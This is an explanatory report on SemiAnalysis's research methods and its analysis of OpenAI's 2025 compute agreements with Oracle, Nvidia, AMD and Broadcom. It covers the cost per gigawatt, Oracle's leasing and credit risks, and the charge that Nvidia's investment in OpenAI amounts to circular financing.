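# SemiAnalysis on OpenAI's 2025 compute deals with Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and Oracle

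## The research firm, the four deals and the cost of a gigawatt

Between July and October 2025, OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, announced agreements with four suppliers for tens of gigawatts of computing capacity. A gigawatt (GW) is a billion watts of electrical power, and the AI industry uses it to measure the size of data centers. Oracle, a software and cloud company, agreed to provide data centers. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, its rival AMD, and Broadcom, which develops chips to other companies' designs, agreed to supply the hardware inside them. OpenAI could not pay for all this out of its revenue, so each agreement raised the questions of who would fund the capacity and who would lose money if OpenAI could not meet its commitments. SemiAnalysis, a research firm in San Francisco, was writing about OpenAI's need for capital before any of the four deals became public.

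### SemiAnalysis and its methods

Dylan Patel started SemiAnalysis in 2020 as a blog about semiconductors, after years of moderating hardware forums and two years as a quantitative analyst at a small risk firm. In Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, a 2026 podcast interview, he said the firm had 90 staff, a mix of engineers and former hedge fund people. The newsletter has more than 318,000 subscribers by SemiAnalysis' count. Most pay nothing and a minority pay $500 a year, according to Longport's *Both Analyst and Investor*, and subscriptions bring in only a fraction of the revenue. The firm also does consulting and sells fourteen "institutional models", which are large datasets with forecasts.

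SemiAnalysis' *Datacenter Industry Model*, which covers more than 6,000 sites, matters most for judging whether OpenAI's capacity will exist on time. Analysts first look for land purchases, zoning changes and permits in county records. Once building starts, software compares successive satellite pictures and flags grading, foundations and steel. When the shell is up, the analysts estimate its capacity from the roofline, the generator yard and the cooling plant. They use utility filings and freedom-of-information requests to learn when the power will arrive. Finally, they compare each operator's sites with the chips they think it is receiving to find out which operators will run short of electricity. They use this evidence to estimate when each site will be ready, and write a note when their date differs from the operator's.

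Satellite pictures are good evidence that a building exists, but not of who rents it or at what price, so the firm relies on talking to people for that information. Patel goes to more than 40 industry conferences a year. He told Sequoia's hosts that he learns there which company supplies which, even when neither has disclosed it, and roughly what a given chemical costs. Outsiders cannot check these conversations.

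A third method, used in SemiAnalysis' *AI Cloud TCO Model*, is to calculate total cost of ownership (TCO), the full cost of buying and running computing hardware over its life. The model combines the servers' purchase price and power draw, the cost of space and electricity, and the cost of capital into an hourly cost, which a buyer can compare with the rental price.

Little of this is open to the public. A newsletter subscription does not include the models, and many of the newsletter's articles stop after a few free paragraphs. In the free part of *OpenAI Stargate Joint Venture Demystified*, Patel, Knuhtsen and colleagues (2025) wrote that only the first phase of Stargate, OpenAI's data center program, was certain, and that the Japanese investor SoftBank had nowhere near enough money for it. The structure and the cost breakdown were for paying subscribers. They also claimed to have pointed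 out OpenAI's capital needs months before, and to have described the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, publicly four months earlier and in their models before that. Only customers can check the claim about the models, though anyone can look up the public article.

Those customers include the companies under study. AI Engineer's *Semiconductor and AI infrastructure research* lists AI companies, chipmakers, cloud providers and investors among them. SemiAnalysis also runs InferenceX, a public benchmark of how well different chips run AI models, on more than $50 million of donated hardware. Patel named OpenAI and Oracle among the contributors of computing time, and Nvidia and AMD among the collaborators. He did not name Broadcom, the fifth company in the four deals.

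SemiAnalysis' customers want different answers, which discourages a simple slant. A fund betting against Nvidia needs accurate numbers as much as Nvidia's suppliers do, though all of them have more reason to buy data on a building boom than on a quiet industry. Patel has also annoyed Nvidia, the company he watches most closely. He told The Information that Nvidia once briefly barred him from its events after he published details of an upcoming conference. In 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, praised InferenceX on stage, and several days later Patel published a pessimistic note about the company's next chips. SemiAnalysis' *Compliance Polices* require staff to get approval before every personal trade and restrict their dealing in hundreds of AI and chip securities. These rules are sensible, though only the firm itself vouches for them. The firm also issues no ratings or price targets.

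### What the companies announced

OpenAI's *Stargate advances with 4.5 GW partnership with Oracle* (2025) gave a capacity of 4.5 GW but no price. The Wall Street Journal then reported a five-year, $300 billion contract starting in 2027, for about as much power as 4 million American households use, as summarized in The Decoder's *OpenAI signs $300 billion cloud contract with Oracle, according to WSJ*. On September 23, OpenAI (2025) confirmed a value of more than $300 billion "over the next five years", which does not quite fit a 2027 start, and changed the capacity to "up to" 4.5 GW.

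OpenAI announced the chip agreements over three weeks, with Nvidia on September 22 (OpenAI, 2025), AMD on October 6 (OpenAI, 2025) and Broadcom on October 13 (OpenAI, 2025). AMD's *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing with the US securities regulator, contains the legal details missing from the AMD announcement.

| Partner | Announcement | Capacity | Money | Schedule | Legal status when announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
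| Oracle | OpenAI, July 22, 2025 | 4.5 GW of data centers | More than $300 billion over about five years | From 2027, according to The Decoder | An agreement; a signed contract, by press accounts |
| Nvidia | OpenAI, September 22, 2025 | At least 10 GW | Nvidia to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in steps, as each gigawatt goes in | First phase in the second half of 2026 | Letter of intent, not binding |
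| AMD | OpenAI, October 6, 2025 | 6 GW | Warrant for up to 160 million AMD shares at $0.01 each | First gigawatt from the second half of 2026 | Definitive agreement; purchase binding for the first gigawatt only, according to AMD |
| Broadcom | OpenAI, October 13, 2025 | 10 GW of chips that OpenAI designs | No figure | Start in the second half of 2026, finish by the end of 2029 | Term sheet for the racks; no binding quantity announced |

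The headline numbers were larger than what anyone had promised. Nvidia's deal remained a letter of intent, which sets out planned terms but does not yet bind the parties. The two companies had hoped to settle the details within weeks, but on December 2, more than two months later, Nvidia's finance chief Colette Kress told investors that there was still no definitive agreement (Roytburg, 2025, *Nvidia CFO admits the $100 billion OpenAI megadeal ‘still’ isn’t signed*). OpenAI was buying Nvidia's chips only indirectly, through cloud companies such as Microsoft and Oracle. By February 2026, Huang had told reporters in Taipei that the $100 billion "was never a commitment", according to Fortune (2026). Outlook Business' *Nvidia to Invest $30Bn in OpenAI, Previous $100Bn Partnership Plan Scrapped* reports that a smaller investment of $30 billion was to replace it.

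AMD's deal was firmer, but OpenAI committed to buying only the first of the six gigawatts. It would have to buy the other five, directly or through others, to collect all the shares under the warrant, which is a right to buy shares at a fixed price once stated conditions are met. In June 2026, Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, told analysts that a contract now covered 1.3 GW of the planned 10 GW, for deployment in 2027, according to MarketBeat's *Broadcom Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). Together, these commitments cover 2.3 GW of the 16 GW that AMD and Broadcom had announced.

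Oracle's contract is therefore the odd one out, a very large sum under signature, and its weak point is OpenAI's ability to pay.

The three chip deals add up to 26 GW, but adding Oracle's 4.5 GW would probably count some capacity twice, because Oracle supplies data centers and the chip companies supply the hardware inside them. AMD's filing counts chips that third parties buy for OpenAI's use, and some of Broadcom's racks will go into partners' data centers.

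### What a gigawatt costs

In a podcast interview on September 30, 2025, eight days after the Nvidia announcement, Patel said that one gigawatt takes about $50 billion of capital expenditure (capex), the upfront spending on buildings, chips and equipment (transcript in The Singju Post's *Inside the Trillion-Dollar AI Buildout*, 2025). About $35 billion of that goes to Nvidia, and the remaining $15 billion or so covers the building, its power and cooling, and other suppliers' equipment. Renting the same gigawatt costs $10 to 15 billion a year under a five-year contract, or $50 to 75 billion in total. At these rates, 10 GW costs $500 billion to build or $100 to 150 billion a year to rent.

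Patel gave these as round numbers in conversation, without showing how he derived them. OpenAI and its partners had promised in January 2025 to spend $500 billion on 10 GW, which also works out to $50 billion per gigawatt, and Nvidia's own figure was $50 to 60 billion. The brokerage Bernstein put the total lower, at about $35 billion, as Investing.com reported in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025). Its analysts started from a single GB200 NVL72, a cabinet in which Nvidia wires 72 chips together to work as one machine. They priced it at $5.9 million, with $3.4 million for computing hardware and $2.5 million for physical infrastructure. By those figures, a gigawatt holds about 5,900 cabinets, and their computing hardware costs about $20 billion, well below the $35 billion that Patel said would go to Nvidia alone.

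Bernstein explained the gap by saying that Nvidia had later generations of chips in mind, and figures from 2026 support this. Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* reports an estimate by Young Liu, chairman of the electronics manufacturer Foxconn, of up to $47 billion for a gigawatt of Vera Rubin, the Nvidia platform on which OpenAI's agreement was to start. He counted up to 3,557 racks at roughly $9.1 million each, which puts the racks at $32.4 billion and everything else at $14.6 billion. That is close to Patel's split, although some of the rack money goes to suppliers other than Nvidia. A gigawatt supports fewer of the newer racks because each draws more power (about 280 kilowatts, against 170 on Bernstein's figures), but the hardware costs more per watt, about $32 against $20. Bernstein's lower number may well be right for 2025 hardware,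 but Patel's is the better guide to what OpenAI was planning to install.

The figure of $50 billion per gigawatt is a guide only to Nvidia's machines. According to Bernstein, AMD and Broadcom have talked of $15 to 20 billion in sales per gigawatt, about half of what Patel estimates goes to Nvidia. Those two companies account for 16 of the 26 GW, so if their figures hold, multiplying all 26 GW by $50 billion would overstate the total.

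SemiAnalysis was still using $50 billion per gigawatt in August 2026, for data centers that SpaceX plans to build (Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos, 2026). Epoch AI, a research group, publishes its own cost breakdown, but its server and network costs come from SemiAnalysis' public estimates, so agreement between the two would be weaker evidence for the figure than it seems.

The rental price fits the one large contract whose terms are known. Oracle's $300 billion for 4.5 GW over five years comes to $13.3 billion per gigawatt per year, in the upper half of Patel's range. The match shows little more than consistency, since Patel had the Oracle contract in mind and mentioned it in the same interview.

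By his figures for rent and construction, the landlord's margin can be thin. At $10 billion a year, five years of rent cover the $50 billion of construction but leave nothing for interest or for electricity, which Wccftech puts at $1.3 billion a year for a gigawatt of Vera Rubin. At $15 billion a year, the landlord has $25 billion left after construction, or about $18 billion after electricity, and must still pay interest and staff. The landlord's profit therefore depends on getting a rent near the top of the range, or on the hardware still earning money in its sixth year.

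### Why OpenAI needs others to pay first

Patel estimated that OpenAI's revenue in late September 2025 was running at $15 or 16 billion a year. TechSpot put annual revenue at about $10 billion and reported that the company had told investors to expect no profit until 2029, with losses of up to $44 billion before then. On either figure, the rent on a single gigawatt would take up most or all of OpenAI's revenue.

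In the Singju Post transcript, Patel explains why OpenAI signed anyway. A company needs a cluster of chips before it can train a model, and more chips before it can sell the model's use. Customers then take time to find out what a new model is good for, so the company spends money years before earning it back, as with railways and power stations. AI is particularly difficult, according to Patel, because each further step in a model's ability takes about ten times the computing power of the last one, so every round of spending has to be far larger than the business the previous round created.

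OpenAI's rivals Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta can afford this spending because they have large profits from older businesses, though Patel noted that even Meta went to the investment firm Apollo for a $30 billion deal on a data center in Louisiana. OpenAI has no older business, so it needs companies that will, in Patel's words, "spend the capex ahead of the curve" and trust it to pay the rent afterwards. He framed the question as whose balance sheet would back the building.

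The claim that OpenAI must keep up or be beaten is harder to establish than the claim that it lacks the cash. Patel's evidence is that OpenAI got ahead by using far more computing power on GPT-3 and GPT-4 than others were willing to. He also pointed out that OpenAI was limiting how much even paying customers could use, which suggested it could not meet demand. But he gave a counterexample too. GPT-4.5 was larger and smarter than earlier models, but OpenAI could not run it at a reasonable cost or speed, so the extra computing power did not produce a product that people wanted to use. He also acknowledged many investors' fear that if the models stop improving after someone has spent $500 billion, the money will never earn a return.

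OpenAI also had fewer willing partners than the size of the industry suggests. Patel said Google and Amazon will pay up front for data centers full of chips they design themselves, but not necessarily for the same capacity in Nvidia chips. Nvidia therefore had a reason to invest in a customer, in effect taking equity instead of cutting its prices. OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft had soured somewhat. That left Oracle to make what Patel called "a massive bet", though he ranked its balance sheet below those of Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta.

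## Oracle's cloud contracts and whether OpenAI can pay

Other companies build the data centers where Oracle houses OpenAI's computers. At Abilene, Texas, the first of these sites and the furthest along, a developer called Crusoe puts up the buildings, eight of them on 1,100 acres according to Oracle (2025). Oracle leases the buildings from Crusoe for 15 years, and buys and runs the Nvidia chips inside them. OpenAI rents the machines from Oracle for about five years. Safra Catz, then Oracle's chief executive, told analysts in September 2025 that the company owned the equipment but not the buildings or the land, according to Constellation Research's *Oracle Q1 misses, but sees OCI revenue surging over next 4 years*.

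### Two risks at Abilene

This chain exists because developers need longer contracts than AI companies will sign. Ontiveros, Patel and Nishball (2025), in *How Oracle Is Winning the AI Compute Market*, explain that a developer needs seven to nine years to earn back the cost of a data center, while contracts for AI chips often run two or three years and at most about five. Some newer developers, many of them former cryptocurrency miners, had sites with plenty of power but no tenant that a lender would trust for a decade. Oracle was willing to sign for 15 years and had an investment-grade credit rating, which meant rating agencies thought it unlikely to default.

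SemiAnalysis estimates that Oracle leased about 220 megawatts (MW) at Abilene in mid-2024 and another 660 MW in early 2025, for $15 to 20 billion in total. Oracle promised a little over $1 billion a year to a developer that had never finished a project of this size. OpenAI's five-year contracts for the same campus come to nearly $10 billion a year. In mid-2024, OpenAI's annualized revenue (a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve) was about $2 billion.

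SemiAnalysis named two risks in this bet. The credit risk is that OpenAI cannot pay its rent. The duration risk is that OpenAI pays for five years and then leaves, while Oracle still owes Crusoe for another ten. By SemiAnalysis's figures, those last ten years would cost Oracle $10 billion to $13 billion, only slightly more than one year of OpenAI's rent. The credit risk is far larger, because if OpenAI stopped paying early, Oracle would be stuck with both the lease and chips that probably cost more than the whole lease. SemiAnalysis still called the deal "a genius play" because it expected AI to keep growing.

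The Abilene contract is easy to confuse with the Stargate joint venture, which OpenAI and its partners announced in January 2025. That June, SemiAnalysis wrote that the joint venture "doesn't really exist", while the Abilene deal was "very real" and already in Oracle's books. It pointed to Oracle's remaining performance obligations (RPO), meaning signed contract revenue not yet earned, which rose in the same quarter as the second Abilene lease. Investors hoping for Stargate money on top of OpenAI's contracts were therefore counting the same demand twice.

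Ed Zitron agrees on this point in *How OpenAI Kills Oracle*, a hostile newsletter article from April 2026. He wrote that nobody had formed the Stargate company fifteen months after the announcement, and that Oracle and its backers were paying for every site.

### What Oracle stands to earn

The $300 billion contract came after Abilene and is much bigger. It costs about $13 billion per gigawatt per year, compared with about $11 billion for Abilene, but both prices are within the range Patel gave for rent.

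In the September 2025 interview that The Singju Post transcribed, Patel said that Oracle would make $100 billion in profit if OpenAI paid, but would be left with the debt it was starting to take on if OpenAI didn't. He expected OpenAI's annualized revenue to rise from about $16 billion to $20 billion by the end of the year, while the Oracle contract alone averages $60 billion a year.

Patel did not show how he got to $100 billion, but other published estimates allow a rough check. Zitron quotes an estimate from the bank TD Cowen of $30 million in computing equipment per megawatt, and Patel has put Nvidia's share of the spending on a gigawatt at $35 billion. The lease cost below is based on the Abilene terms, and the electricity cost is Wccftech's figure of $1.3 billion a year for a gigawatt of Nvidia's newest machines.

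| One gigawatt over five years | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Rent from OpenAI | 67 |
| Computing equipment | 30–35 |
| Lease of the buildings | 6–8 |
| Electricity | 6.5 |
| Left for interest, staff and profit | 18–25 |

For 4.5 GW, that leaves roughly $80 billion to $110 billion. Patel's $100 billion is plausible before interest, but optimistic as "pure cash profit" because Oracle is borrowing much of the money.

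By November 2025, SemiAnalysis had raised its estimates. In *Microsoft's AI Strategy Deconstructed*, Ontiveros, Patel and Xie (2025) wrote that Oracle had signed more than $420 billion of contracts with OpenAI in twelve months, which would bring in about $150 billion of gross profit. That is a gross margin (the share of sales left after direct costs) of 36%. At the same margin, $300 billion of sales would bring in $107 billion. They estimated Oracle's return on its AI investment at 20%, compared with 35 to 40% for Microsoft as a whole.

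The $420 billion is harder to reconcile with later figures. Oracle (2026) reported a total RPO of $664 billion in September 2026. In *AI Patient Zero*, Rod Dubitsky (2026), who thinks Oracle deserves a much lower credit rating, estimates OpenAI's share at about 45%, or about $300 billion. Revenue already earned cannot explain the $120 billion difference, because Oracle's entire cloud infrastructure business took in only $7.4 billion that quarter. SemiAnalysis may have counted agreements that Oracle excludes from its RPO, or one of the two estimates is wrong.

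### Microsoft's pause

SemiAnalysis used the $150 billion to argue that Microsoft had made an expensive mistake by cutting back on data centers. Microsoft had been OpenAI's main provider and, at its peak, signed more than 60% of the leases among the largest cloud companies. From mid-2024 it almost stopped leasing and slowed its own construction. SemiAnalysis counts more than 3.5 GW of capacity that Microsoft would have built by 2028 without the pause. Competitors took over many of the sites. Microsoft also built more slowly than Oracle, which reached first operations at Abilene about 16 months after breaking ground, while Microsoft's Wisconsin campus for OpenAI was still not running two years after work began.

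According to the article, the lost contracts would have added $30 billion a year to Microsoft's gross profit of $194 billion, an increase of "over 18%". The correct figure is about 15%.

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, answered the criticism in an interview with Dylan Patel and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, published with the article. He said he did not want Microsoft to be the host for one customer. SemiAnalysis' own estimates support his case, since they showed OpenAI making up close to half the revenue of Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, within a few years had the pause not happened, and at a lower return than Azure usually earns. The article accepts that the pause was partly a deliberate choice.

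Microsoft has since changed course. In October 2025 it signed a $250 billion agreement with OpenAI, and by August 2026 it had contracted for more than 10 GW that year, according to *SpaceX 10GW in 2027* (Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos, 2026). The paper describes Microsoft as desperately short of computing power for its own products, which supports SemiAnalysis's view that Microsoft underestimated demand.

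The same article favors Nadella, though, on how to use the capacity. The firm estimates that Microsoft gets about $14 million per megawatt per year by renting machines to OpenAI, and could get about $100 million by running OpenAI's models on them and selling the output itself. If so, renting to OpenAI is a poor use of a data center for a company that has that alternative. Oracle has no comparable rights to OpenAI's models.

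### The case that OpenAI will ruin Oracle

Zitron argues that the contract could destroy Oracle even if OpenAI pays. He estimates that the 7.1 GW of planned capacity would cost about $340 billion and bring in about $75 billion a year. At the TD Cowen estimates he cites, $30 million of equipment and $14 million of construction per megawatt, the capacity would cost only $312 billion. His higher total is consistent with the $48 million per megawatt he derives from spending on the first two Abilene buildings.

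Five years of that revenue would be $375 billion. After $340 billion of costs, $35 billion would remain for electricity and interest, which is too little. Zitron expects newer chips to have made the old ones obsolete by then, so Oracle could not earn back the rest.

This conclusion depends on charging the full cost of the buildings to the five years of OpenAI's contract. Construction accounts for about $100 billion at TD Cowen's rate, and Oracle pays for it through fifteen-year leases. If that cost is spread over the leases, the five years can be profitable, as in the table above, but Oracle then needs a tenant for years six to fifteen. Zitron's argument is strongest as a warning about this mismatch between the length of the leases and the length of the contract.

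So far, old chips have kept their value better than he expects. Clay Magouyrk, one of Oracle's two chief executives, said in September 2026 that customers were renewing or taking over expiring chip contracts at prices 20% higher than before, and that most of those chips were at least four years old (quoted in Constellation Research's *Oracle Q1 strong and so is capital expenditures*). But the sample is small, and the renewals took place during a shortage. Converge Digest reports that contracts for only 35,000 chips came up for renewal in the previous quarter, while Zitron counts 450,000 chips planned for Abilene alone.

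Zitron's other argument is about OpenAI's finances. He lists commitments of $300 billion to Oracle, $250 billion to Microsoft, $138 billion to Amazon, $22.4 billion to the cloud company CoreWeave and $20 billion to the chipmaker Cerebras. These add up to about $730 billion, not counting an undisclosed amount for Google. He cites a report in The Information that OpenAI expects to lose more than $167 billion by the end of 2028, even if its annual revenue passes $100 billion.

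### Oracle's record to December 2026

Abilene is behind its backers' original schedule but well ahead of Zitron's forecast. Lancium, which owns the land, had planned to have all 1.2 GW online by the end of 2025. In April 2026 Zitron found two of the eight buildings in service, and his sources said the campus could not be finished before April 2027. Oracle had delivered 42% of the capacity by June, according to The Next Web, and 75% by September, when OpenAI had six buildings with 618 MW. That implies a full capacity of 824 MW for the computing equipment, close to the 880 MW that SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025. On November 20, Oracle described the campus as "nearly complete". These are Oracle's own figures, but it also says that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra there, which would have been impossible if the campus were half empty.

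The other large sites are at an earlier stage. In June, Oracle expected to begin deliveries during 2027 at four of them, in Texas, New Mexico, Michigan and Wisconsin. It now expects to hand over the first racks at Shackelford, the Texas site, within weeks. Zitron did not think any of these sites would be built before 2029, and a first delivery of racks will not show whether he was right. Across all its customers, Oracle delivered 850 MW in the quarter it reported in September, compared with a little over 1.2 GW in the whole previous fiscal year.

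OpenAI was to take a further 700 MW next to the original Abilene campus, but in March 2026 Microsoft agreed to lease that capacity instead. Zitron, citing The Wall Street Journal, writes that lenders did not want to provide more money for capacity meant for Oracle. If that is right, the obstacle was the lenders' lack of confidence, since the site was good enough for Microsoft.

The second was in New Mexico. In September, Oracle sent the developer a force majeure notice, which a company uses to suspend an obligation because of events outside its control, citing possible delays in getting power. Reuters' *Oracle triggers ‘force majeure’ on data centre project over power delays* (2026) quotes a person familiar with the matter as saying that Oracle is itself responsible for securing the power and cannot end the lease under any circumstances. By this account, the notice only lets Oracle pay the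 lower development-stage rent for longer. Oracle said the project was on schedule. Two weeks earlier, 龙's *甲骨文电话会* reports, Magouyrk had told analysts that delays in New Mexico and Wisconsin would not affect results for the fiscal year to May 2027. That could hold even if the power is late, because neither site was due to contribute much that year.

To pay for the chips, Oracle raised $43 billion of debt and $5 billion of equity in the fiscal year to May 2026. It sold another $20 billion of shares over the summer and raised $20 billion more in debt and equity in November, for a total of $88 billion in about 18 months. Dubitsky puts Oracle's debt at $135 billion. He writes that OpenAI is "renting Oracle's investment-grade rating", which is much the same mechanism that SemiAnalysis admired in 2025. He also writes that S&P cut that rating in July to BBB-, one step above junk, and that the New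 Mexico project's $18 billion loan has traded at about 90 cents on the dollar.

Oracle is limiting its new risks by having customers prepay for hardware or supply it themselves. It reported that these arrangements covered $75 billion of the hardware in its large AI contracts by June 2026. Most of them seem to be in contracts it signed after the $300 billion deal, so they do less to reduce its exposure to OpenAI.

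In November, Oracle announced that it had all the money it needed to fulfill the OpenAI contract (Dina (2026), in *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise*). The funding includes credit from suppliers. Oracle does not expect positive free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, until the second half of its 2028 fiscal year, which begins in December 2027. The announcement addresses the doubt about whether Oracle can finish building but not the credit risk, since Oracle's forecasts, including revenue of at least $225 billion in fiscal 2030 (Oracle (2026)), assume that its customers pay.

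### Revenue per megawatt

SemiAnalysis responds to doubts about whether OpenAI can pay by arguing that a data center now earns far more than it costs to rent. In their August 2026 article, Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that OpenAI or Anthropic could take in more than $100 billion a year from one gigawatt of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Renting that gigawatt costs about $12 billion a year, at $3 per chip per hour.

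The revenue estimate comes from a simulation. SemiAnalysis assumes a design for a leading model, since OpenAI and Anthropic keep theirs secret, and calculates how much text the chips could process and produce on a mix of work taken from real sessions with coding agents. It then multiplies those amounts by the prices the labs charge software developers.

If the estimate is right, OpenAI could cover its $60 billion a year to Oracle by selling the output of about 0.6 GW, less than a seventh of the 4.5 GW. It could use the rest to train new models and serve ChatGPT.

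OpenAI was earning far less than this in 2025. Patel expected it to end that year with slightly less than 2 GW and annualized revenue of $20 billion, or a little over $10 billion per gigawatt, which is roughly the rent. OpenAI uses much of its capacity for training or for free ChatGPT users, which earns no money directly, while the simulation covers only chips busy with paid work at full price. Coding agents have raised the value of that work since 2025, and the article mentions a recent acceleration in OpenAI's revenue, though its free part gives no total.

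OpenAI would also need enough buyers. At the simulated rate, all 4.5 GW would bring in $450 billion a year, more than 20 times OpenAI's revenue at the end of 2025. Prices may also fall. Patel said in 2025 that running a model as good as GPT-3 had become about 2,000 times cheaper, so OpenAI can charge today's prices only while its models stay ahead of cheaper ones. The estimate makes it plausible that OpenAI could pay Oracle, which was hard to see from its 2025 accounts, but it does not show that OpenAI will have enough customers.

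The same shortage of computing power partly protects Oracle if OpenAI fails. SemiAnalysis reports prices of up to $50 billion a year for a gigawatt available within months, almost four times what OpenAI pays Oracle. At those prices, Oracle could replace OpenAI at a profit. But OpenAI is most likely to default if demand for AI falls, and Oracle would then have to find new tenants while rents were falling sharply.

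## Nvidia's investment and the charge of circular financing

Oracle spends much of the money it borrows on Nvidia's chips. In September 2025, Nvidia planned to put part of its income from such sales back into OpenAI by buying up to $100 billion of OpenAI's shares. Critics call this circular financing, in which a supplier invests in a customer that then buys the supplier's products. In the interview transcribed by The Singju Post, Patel joked that OpenAI, Oracle and Nvidia had found an "infinite money glitch", then said that this wasn't really what was happening.

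### One gigawatt of Nvidia chips

By Patel's figures, Nvidia receives $35 billion of the cost of a gigawatt and earns a gross margin of 75% on it. Under the letter of intent, Nvidia then returns $10 billion to OpenAI by buying its shares.

| One gigawatt | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Total spending by OpenAI and its partners | 50 |
| Nvidia's revenue | 35 |
| Nvidia's cost of making the hardware | 8.75 |
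| Nvidia's gross profit | 26.25 |
| Nvidia's purchase of OpenAI shares | 10 |
| Money that must come from elsewhere | 40 |

The $10 billion investment is 29% of what Nvidia receives and 38% of its gross profit. Patel said it was "like half" of the gross profit, which is too high even on the rounder numbers he used to explain the deal. With $40 billion of revenue and $10 billion of costs, gross profit would be $30 billion, and the investment would be a third of that. His revenue figure matches a later one from Nvidia (2026), which said on its August 2026 earnings call that its potential revenue from a gigawatt of Vera Rubin was $40 billion.

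Nvidia's money alone could not sustain this loop, because each gigawatt needed another $40 billion from other sources, or $400 billion for all ten. Patel expected lenders, infrastructure funds and real estate investors to provide it through deals much like Oracle's. Nvidia's own risk was small by comparison. Even if its OpenAI shares became worthless, it would still have $25 billion per gigawatt left from its sales, against $8.75 billion in costs.

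### Shares instead of a discount

Patel conceded that the deal was round-tripping "to some extent", but he preferred to describe it as a hidden price cut, because OpenAI could pay for a large part of its chips in shares. Two months later, in *TPUv7*, Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025) used this idea to answer the critics, calling the "circular economy" charge misplaced. They argued that Nvidia keeps AI labs as customers by investing in them rather than by cutting prices, which would lower its gross margin and frighten its shareholders.

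The arithmetic supports SemiAnalysis's claim about Nvidia's margin. A $10 billion discount on a gigawatt would cut Nvidia's margin on that sale from 75% to 65%, and other customers would probably ask for the same terms. If Nvidia buys OpenAI shares instead, it can report the full price as revenue and the shares as an asset.

Google has competed in a similar way. Patel and colleagues say that it invested heavily in Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, and accepted a 15% cap on its stake and no voting rights, to increase the use of its TPUs outside Google. TPUs are AI chips that Google designed for its own workloads. They also say that the smaller cloud companies in which Nvidia has invested treat rival chips as off limits. Both examples make it more believable that Nvidia wanted to protect its position, but they don't settle the critics' question of whether Nvidia's customers could afford the chips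 without its help.

The article also claims that OpenAI had already saved about 30% on its entire Nvidia fleet without using any TPUs, just because it might switch. The threat was credible, since SemiAnalysis estimated that an outside customer could use Google's newest TPU for up to 30% less per hour than Nvidia's GB200, with about 10% less peak computing speed. The text does not explain the fleet-wide saving, which comes from a chart based on the firm's cost model. The figure probably counts the planned investment as a discount, since $10 billion is 29% of $35 billion.

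If so, the claim wrongly counts funding as a discount. When OpenAI sells $10 billion of shares at a fair price, it gets cash to spend on chips, but its existing owners give up a stake worth $10 billion. They save money only if Nvidia pays more than the shares are worth. If the shares were worth $5 billion, the saving would be 14% of the chip price. It would reach 29% only if the shares were worth nothing. The free part of the article gives no value for the shares, so it does not address this objection. OpenAI would still have gained a willing investor, which matters to a company short of cash.

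The word "already" was also premature. When the article appeared, on November 28, 2025, Nvidia and OpenAI had still not signed a definitive agreement.

### What Nvidia invested

Nvidia and OpenAI never signed a final agreement for the full $100 billion. Nvidia warned in its November 2025 quarterly report that the investment might not go ahead, according to ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site. At the end of January 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that the plan was frozen. Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, denied this but told reporters that the company would consider OpenAI's funding rounds "one at a time" (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Investment Wasn't 'a Commitment,' Nvidia's Huang Says*, 2026). In March he said that investing $100 billion was "probably not in the cards" because OpenAI planned to go public (Bloomberg, *Nvidia CEO Huang Rules Out $100 Billion OpenAI Investment*, 2026). By then Nvidia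 had invested $30 billion.

Nvidia's $30 billion investment is small compared with what OpenAI plans to buy. Nvidia's *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence*, a blog post from August 2026, puts OpenAI's existing and planned commitments at about 12 GW. The post values 16 GW at roughly $600 billion through 2030, so 12 GW would be worth about $450 billion. Even if the shares turned out to be worthless, OpenAI would have saved only about 7% on these chips, far less than 30%.

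Nvidia bought $58.1 billion of AI companies' stock in the nine months to October 2026, up from $4.95 billion in the same period a year earlier, according to Osmonbekov (2026, *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies' stock in 9 months*). Its share purchases rose from about 3% of its revenue to 20%. SemiAnalysis called the circularity charge misplaced when they were still near 3%.

### Lucent and the case against Nvidia

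A few days after the letter of intent, Kahn (2025), in *Nvidia's $100 billion OpenAI investment raises eyebrows and a key question*, asked what share of the spending on AI was Nvidia's own money returning to it through its customers. Critics often compare Nvidia with Lucent, an American maker of telephone equipment. In the late 1990s, Lucent lent money to young telecom companies so that they could buy its products, which made demand look stronger than it was. By 2000 it had promised about $8 billion in loans and guarantees, roughly a quarter of a year's revenue. When the telecom boom ended, many of these companies went bankrupt, and Lucent lost both the loans and the customers.

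Buying shares instead of lending helps OpenAI more than Nvidia. OpenAI never has to repay the money, so the investment adds nothing to the debts that could bankrupt it. But if OpenAI fails, its lenders must be repaid before shareholders such as Nvidia get anything.

The critics' case can hold even if Nvidia supplies only a minority of the money. In the example above, Nvidia invests $10 billion and sells $35 billion of hardware. If the other investors would not have invested without Nvidia, the whole sale depends on its $10 billion. The sales then look like evidence of demand, which raises the value of AI companies and helps them finance more chips.

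Nvidia's profits also depend on those valuations. Nvidia (2026) reported gains of $23.7 billion on its shareholdings in the first half of its fiscal year, about a sixth of its profit before tax, though not all of the shares are in customers. The gains fell to $1.8 billion in the following quarter. James Kisner, an analyst at Water Tower Research, told Osmonbekov that Nvidia was "double exposed", because a slump in AI spending would reduce both its chip sales and the value of its investments.

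In some newer deals, Nvidia also promises to rent computing capacity from the cloud companies that buy its chips. These commitments came to $36 billion in July 2026 and shrink as other customers use the capacity. They seem more circular than the OpenAI investment, since Nvidia would be renting machines it had just sold. They also give the cloud companies a minimum income to borrow against, and Nvidia gets a share of any revenue above that minimum.

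Tunguz (2026), a venture investor, sees a further sign of such financing in the time Nvidia's customers take to pay, which has risen from an average of 45 days to 60. Colette Kress, then Nvidia's finance chief and now its interim chief executive, attributed this to large orders from customers with investment-grade ratings. If she is right, Nvidia gave the extra time to the buyers least likely to default.

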